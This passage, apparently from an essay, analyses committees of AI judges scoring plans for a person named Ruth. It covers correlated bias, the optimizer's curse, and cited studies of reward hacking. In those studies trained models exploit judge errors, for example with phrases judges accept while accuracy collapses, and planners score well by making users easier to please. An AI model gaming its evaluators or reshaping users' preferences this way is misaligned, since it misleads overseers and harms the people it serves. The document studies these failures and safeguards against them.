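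4. Divide the 200 verdicts that were not reserved, including the first 60, in proportion to how common each kind of plan is times the standard deviation of its gap. If that standard deviation is 1 for social plans and 3 for work plans, the proportions are 0.8 to 0.6, which means about 114 social verdicts and 86 work verdicts. The variance of the overall estimate is then about 25% lower than with 160 and 40.
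5. Use the verdicts for correction before using them for training. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found that correction with even a small human sample can reduce bias, and warns that the amount of data needed for fine-tuning is hard to predict.

If the designer trains the judges on some of these verdicts, only the rest can be used to measure the bias. Splitting the verdicts in half is simplest but wastes data. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) instead divides them into several groups and corrects each group with a model trained on the others, which gave narrower margins of error than a single split. Verdicts that the designer uses to choose between prompts or models also count towards the 240.

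## Using the committee for many decisions in a row

A bias too small to detect with 240 real verdicts can still matter if the system acts on the committee's verdict every day. Suppose the committee rates how Ruth will spend each of T evenings. Let b be its constant bias per evening and s the standard deviation of its random error, and assume for now that the random errors are independent from evening to evening. After T evenings the bias has added up to bT, but the random errors partly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of only s√T. The table uses b = 0.05 and T = 1,000, a little under three years.

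| | Total bias | Spread of total random error | Bias overtakes random error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, s = 1 | 50 | 32 | 400 evenings |
| Committee, s = 0.2 | 50 | 6 | 16 evenings |

The last column comes from setting bT equal to s√T, which gives T = (s/b)². One judge has about a 6% chance of not overrating the evenings in total, because its random errors may outweigh the bias. The committee has practically no such chance, because averaging shrinks the random errors but leaves the bias.

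Cutting s from 1 to 0.2 would take 25 fully independent judges. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, adding more judges can't bring s below 0.63, and even with an unlimited committee the bias overtakes the random error after 160 evenings. Detecting such a small bias also takes many real verdicts. If the gap between real and simulated verdicts has a standard deviation of 1, measuring the bias with a standard error of 0.025 takes 1,600 of them.

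It is also optimistic to assume that the committee's errors are independent from one evening to the next. Suppose the 1,000 evenings consist of 20 kinds of plan, each repeated 50 times, and the committee makes the same error every time it rates the same kind. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.63, their total has a standard deviation of 50 × 0.63 × √20, or about 141, compared with about 20 if the errors were independent across all 1,000 evenings.

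### Choosing the highest-scored plan

So far the committee has only rated plans. A system that also chooses among them will tend to choose plans the committee overrates, because a plan can score high either by being good or because an error raised its score. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is right on average. If three options have the same true value, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 too high on average.

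The effect shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, though more slowly than the original paper reported. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction, the average overestimate falls to 0.54 when the gap between true values is 1, and to 0.21 when the gap is 2. The chance of choosing the best option rises from 33% to 73% and 92%, respectively.

The more plans a committee chooses between, the more it overrates the winner. The next table shows the size of this error when all the plans are equally good, in standard deviations of a single judge's error. It assumes that judges' errors are normally distributed and independent from plan to plan.

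| Plans | One judge | Ten judges, r = 0.4 | Unlimited judges, r = 0.4 | Ten independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.70 | 1.59 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.61 | 2.44 | 1.22 |

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, even a committee with unlimited members overrates the winner of 100 plans by about 1.6 standard deviations. That correlation is not a pessimistic assumption, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured 0.56 among three leading models from different companies.

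Only errors that differ from plan to plan affect which plan the committee chooses. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the committee overrates the winner among K plans by at most the constant bias plus √(2v ln K) on average, where v measures the spread of the committee's error after averaging. For a search that learns from earlier scores, this guarantee holds only if the judges remain right on average about the plans it produces next.

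A plan can be a good choice even if the committee overrates it. If 100 plans are equally good, the designer loses nothing by choosing the overrated one, though it will disappoint. If their true values have a standard deviation of 1, a designer with perfect knowledge would, on average, choose a plan 2.5 points better than the mean. Using an unlimited committee with r = 0.4, the designer would choose one that is 2.1 points better and overrated by 0.85. With a single judge, the chosen plan would be 1.8 points better and overrated by 1.8. With errors like these, the designer should still choose the highest-scored plan but expect less of it than its score suggests. The choice becomes harmful when a few plans please the judges enormously for bad reasons, as siren worlds do, because a wide search is likely to find them.

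A judge can score well in tests and still choose poorly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied a judge used to pick the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, yet its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choices that perfect choices would have achieved. Much of the 0.47 came from differences between prompts, since some tend to get better answers than others. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and coarse scores left 67% of pairs tied. A committee could similarly predict that Ruth enjoys Saturdays more than Mondays but fail to predict which plan she would prefer for this Saturday. In a test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%.

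Choosing repeatedly on the same evidence makes the problem worse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions, score four rewrites at a time, and keep the best if it beat the current version. When each loop reused the same 16 test questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on them than on 600 separate questions. With 256 reused questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, so the loop had many chances to keep a harmful rewrite that happened to score well. If a system kept revising how it plans Ruth's months and tested each revision on the same 16 weeks of her record, it would probably report improvements that she didn't notice.

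### What happened when models trained against several judges

Developers of chatbots have already encountered this problem with reward models, which are trained on people's choices between answers and then used to score new ones. A chatbot trained to get high scores improves for a while, then begins to exploit the reward model's errors, so its scores keep rising while its answers get worse. An ensemble of reward models counts as a committee here, although its members do not imitate particular people.

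The early evidence was encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and used a much larger model as a stand-in for human judgment. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. When a program picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the researchers had reversed a quarter of the training labels. In this test, using the lowest score or penalizing disagreement prevented results from getting worse as the program chose from more answers, but the plain average did not always prevent this when the labels were noisy.

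When the researchers trained the chatbot on the scores instead, the cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for departing from the chatbot's original behaviour eliminated it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance suffered. These results probably overstate how well ensembles correct shared error, because the reversed labels were random noise, which several models can partly cancel, and the stand-in for human judgment was itself a reward model.

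Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked more closely at what the members had in common. Most reward models begin as a general language model, which developers pretrain on a large body of text and then train further on people's choices. The researchers pretrained five models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each. Reward models from the same pretraining overrated the same answers, so they were poor checks on one another. Those from different pretrainings disagreed more, and two of them picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time.

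The ensemble did better when its members had different pretraining. On a task of summarising online posts, a larger model rated the chosen summary above an ordinary one 90% of the time when this ensemble chose it, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 85.3% when a typical single reward model did.

Even in the more diverse ensembles, every member wrongly rewarded some of the same habits. Chatbots trained on their scores put roughly half their answers into lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that can be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves a chatbot towards answers unlike any that people had judged, and that the reward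 models all extend what they learned to these answers in the same wrong way. When that happens, the error can't be detected by looking for disagreement between the members.

Using judge models from different companies has helped little under prolonged training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a paper from January 2026, rewarded a model for solutions to mathematics problems that four models judged correct. It reports that the reward was smoother with four judges than with one, but in both cases accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which most of the judges accepted.

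In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) give the clearest account of which errors survive training. They trained small language models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know", and a judge decided which answers earned a reward. When a judge wrongly accepted a particular answer, the trained model memorised it for that question, and only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. But when a judge doubted answers to a whole kind of question, the doubt carried over to new questions of that kind. In the 750 training questions, the model correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Austria-Hungary. A strict majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of those answers. On new questions, the two models trained on the vote's verdicts then refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

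Strictness explains part of this. When a grader had the right answers but also rejected enough answers at random to make its students equally reluctant to answer, one model lost 19% of those capitals and the other lost 50%. The judges' shared doubt caused the rest of the loss, which did not show in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate. The trained models also refused many capitals that their own judge would have accepted. If Ruth's judges are only slightly biased against difficult projects, a planner trained on their verdicts might stop proposing such projects altogether, and its average rating could still look good.

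### When the plans change Ruth

A planned month may change Ruth, whereas chatbot answers don't change the judges. Suppose the committee predicts that she will rate a month of parties 7, and she rates the first one 4. If each month of parties raises her rating by 0.3 points, she will rate them 7 ten months later. The committee's error will have disappeared even though the committee hasn't improved. A designer who compares the predictions with Ruth's ratings would see the error shrink steadily, just as if the system had learned about her.

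Feedback can also keep a mistake from being corrected. If the system reads Ruth's frowns as dislike and stops proposing projects, her record soon contains no projects that could contradict the inference. Video and shopping platforms have a similar problem, because their recommendations shape what people do and that behaviour becomes training data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) found that an intervention that changed what the recommender showed brought in new data, which let the system correct mistaken estimates of users' tastes. Occasionally offering Ruth a project against the committee's advice, with her agreement, could provide the data to correct a mistake about her.

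Even brief contact with a system may shift what people choose. In two experiments from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. They chose immediately afterwards, so these experiments do not show that the shift lasts.

Standard methods for training AI systems assume that preferences stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that this assumption can reward a system for influencing people in ways they would not want. A planner scored on Ruth's satisfaction can score well by finding months she likes or by making her easier to please. The paper compares eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences change. Each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be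 useful.

This is a problem for any committee that tries to predict what Ruth would say after living through the month, because the plan will have partly shaped the Ruth who answers. If she has come to love parties, her high rating may reflect a real discovery about herself, or ten months without an alternative. Asking the earlier Ruth would not settle the matter, because she knew less about parties. More accurate judges would predict the later Ruth's rating better, but they would not show which explanation is right.

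### Simulated people in unfamiliar situations

Repeated use can also change the situations the judges face. Wei Dai raised this worry about a proposal in which AI systems debate a question and simulated humans judge the debate. The process could push the simulated people into situations unlike those their models learned from, gradually or suddenly, by accident or by design. The models may then stop predicting what the real people would say. Even an accurate model may be of little use, because the real person would be confused in that situation too.

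Dai identifies philosophy as people's way of dealing with unfamiliar questions, but it is slow and may be hard for a machine to learn. He also thinks that people easily accept bad philosophical arguments and are then difficult to talk out of them. A simulated judge that reasons for a long time about a strange proposal might therefore reach a conclusion that depends on which argument it met first. An input might also work on a person as a "jailbreak" works on a chatbot, producing approval that has little to do with the proposal's merits.

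One reply to Dai is to keep the questions similar to those the judges trained on and to keep training the judges while the system is in use. Another is to find the limits of the judges' competence without trying to extend those limits. Physicists could tell that Newton's laws were failing at some speeds and sizes before they had a replacement, and a committee might likewise report that a question lies outside the range where the committee has been tested. The system would then do less, but more safely.

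Dai doubts that we can describe that range for human values. He argues that we can point to cases where a theory fails but have no formal account of where it holds. He also worries that a developer whose system declines unfamiliar questions may lose to a competitor whose system answers them. The physics comparison does seem too favourable to Ruth's committee, because speed and size are obvious things to measure, while nobody knows which features of a month would make her judges unreliable.

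### Safeguards and their limits

Fresh human verdicts are the best-supported safeguard. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, giving the judges the true answer in 10% of cases kept accuracy stable, and doing so in 1% prevented most of the collapse. Those answers were exact and available immediately, whereas Ruth's verdicts are noisy and she can give them only after the event. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused questions removed the exaggeration of progress on average, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

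The checks have to include plans the system chose, because a correction calibrated on randomly selected plans misses the extra overrating that comes from picking the highest-rated plan. The designer should also ask Ruth how her month went, because that is a separate judgment from approving a plan on paper. Checking a random 5% of the 1,000 evenings has about a 92% chance of catching at least one case of a fault that affects 50 of them. If the fault affects only ten, the checks have about a 60% chance of missing it entirely.

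Cautious scoring, which subtracts a penalty when the judges disagree, requires fewer resources. Suppose four judges rate a quiet month 7, 7, 7 and 7, and a month with the project 9, 9, 9 and 5. The project has the higher average, 8, but its ratings have a variance of 3. Subtracting half the variance, the weight that worked best for Coste and colleagues when choosing among finished answers, gives 6.5, so the quiet month wins. This is wise if the 5 reflects something the other judges missed, but it is a mistake if that judge malfunctioned, and it penalises the project unfairly if the judge models someone with different tastes. Cautious scoring has not reliably helped in later work either. In a small audit by Afrin and Shihab, with five judges choosing among 32 answers to each mathematics problem, none of the alternative rules clearly chose better answers than the plain average.

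Smith and Winkler recommend a different kind of caution, "disciplined skepticism", which pulls each estimate towards the typical value and pulls noisier estimates more strongly. Suppose plans are worth 6 on average, their true values have a variance of 1, and the committee's error has a variance of 0.4. A score of 9 then becomes 6 + 3 × 1/1.4, or about 8.1. This removes the expected disappointment if the variances are right. But a designer who estimates the error variance from the judges' disagreement will miss the error they share and adjust too little.

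Limiting the search reduces overrating but also gives up some real improvement. In the earlier example where the plans' true values vary, considering 16 plans instead of 100 reduces the winner's overrating from 0.85 to 0.6 and the true gain from 2.1 to 1.5. The smaller search is worse if the judges' errors are all moderate, but better if the other 84 plans include something that the judges disastrously misread. Stopping a training run before accuracy falls has a similar effect, but the designer needs real verdicts to know when to stop.

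Limiting the system's influence addresses the changes in Ruth herself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline. For Ruth, the baseline might be the months she would have planned for herself. Nobody can observe those months, and the limit depends on which baseline the designer chooses.

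Finally, the system can hand a decision to Ruth whenever the judges disagree. This catches idiosyncratic errors and many real differences, but misses errors that the judges share. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 84 wrong verdicts that one judge had given with great confidence, and the median of three language models repeated 73 of them.

The system should therefore also ask her when a plan is unlike anything that real people have judged, even if the committee is unanimous. It has to compare each plan with the original human data. If it compares each month's plan only with the previous month's, small changes can add up to a large one without the system ever asking her.
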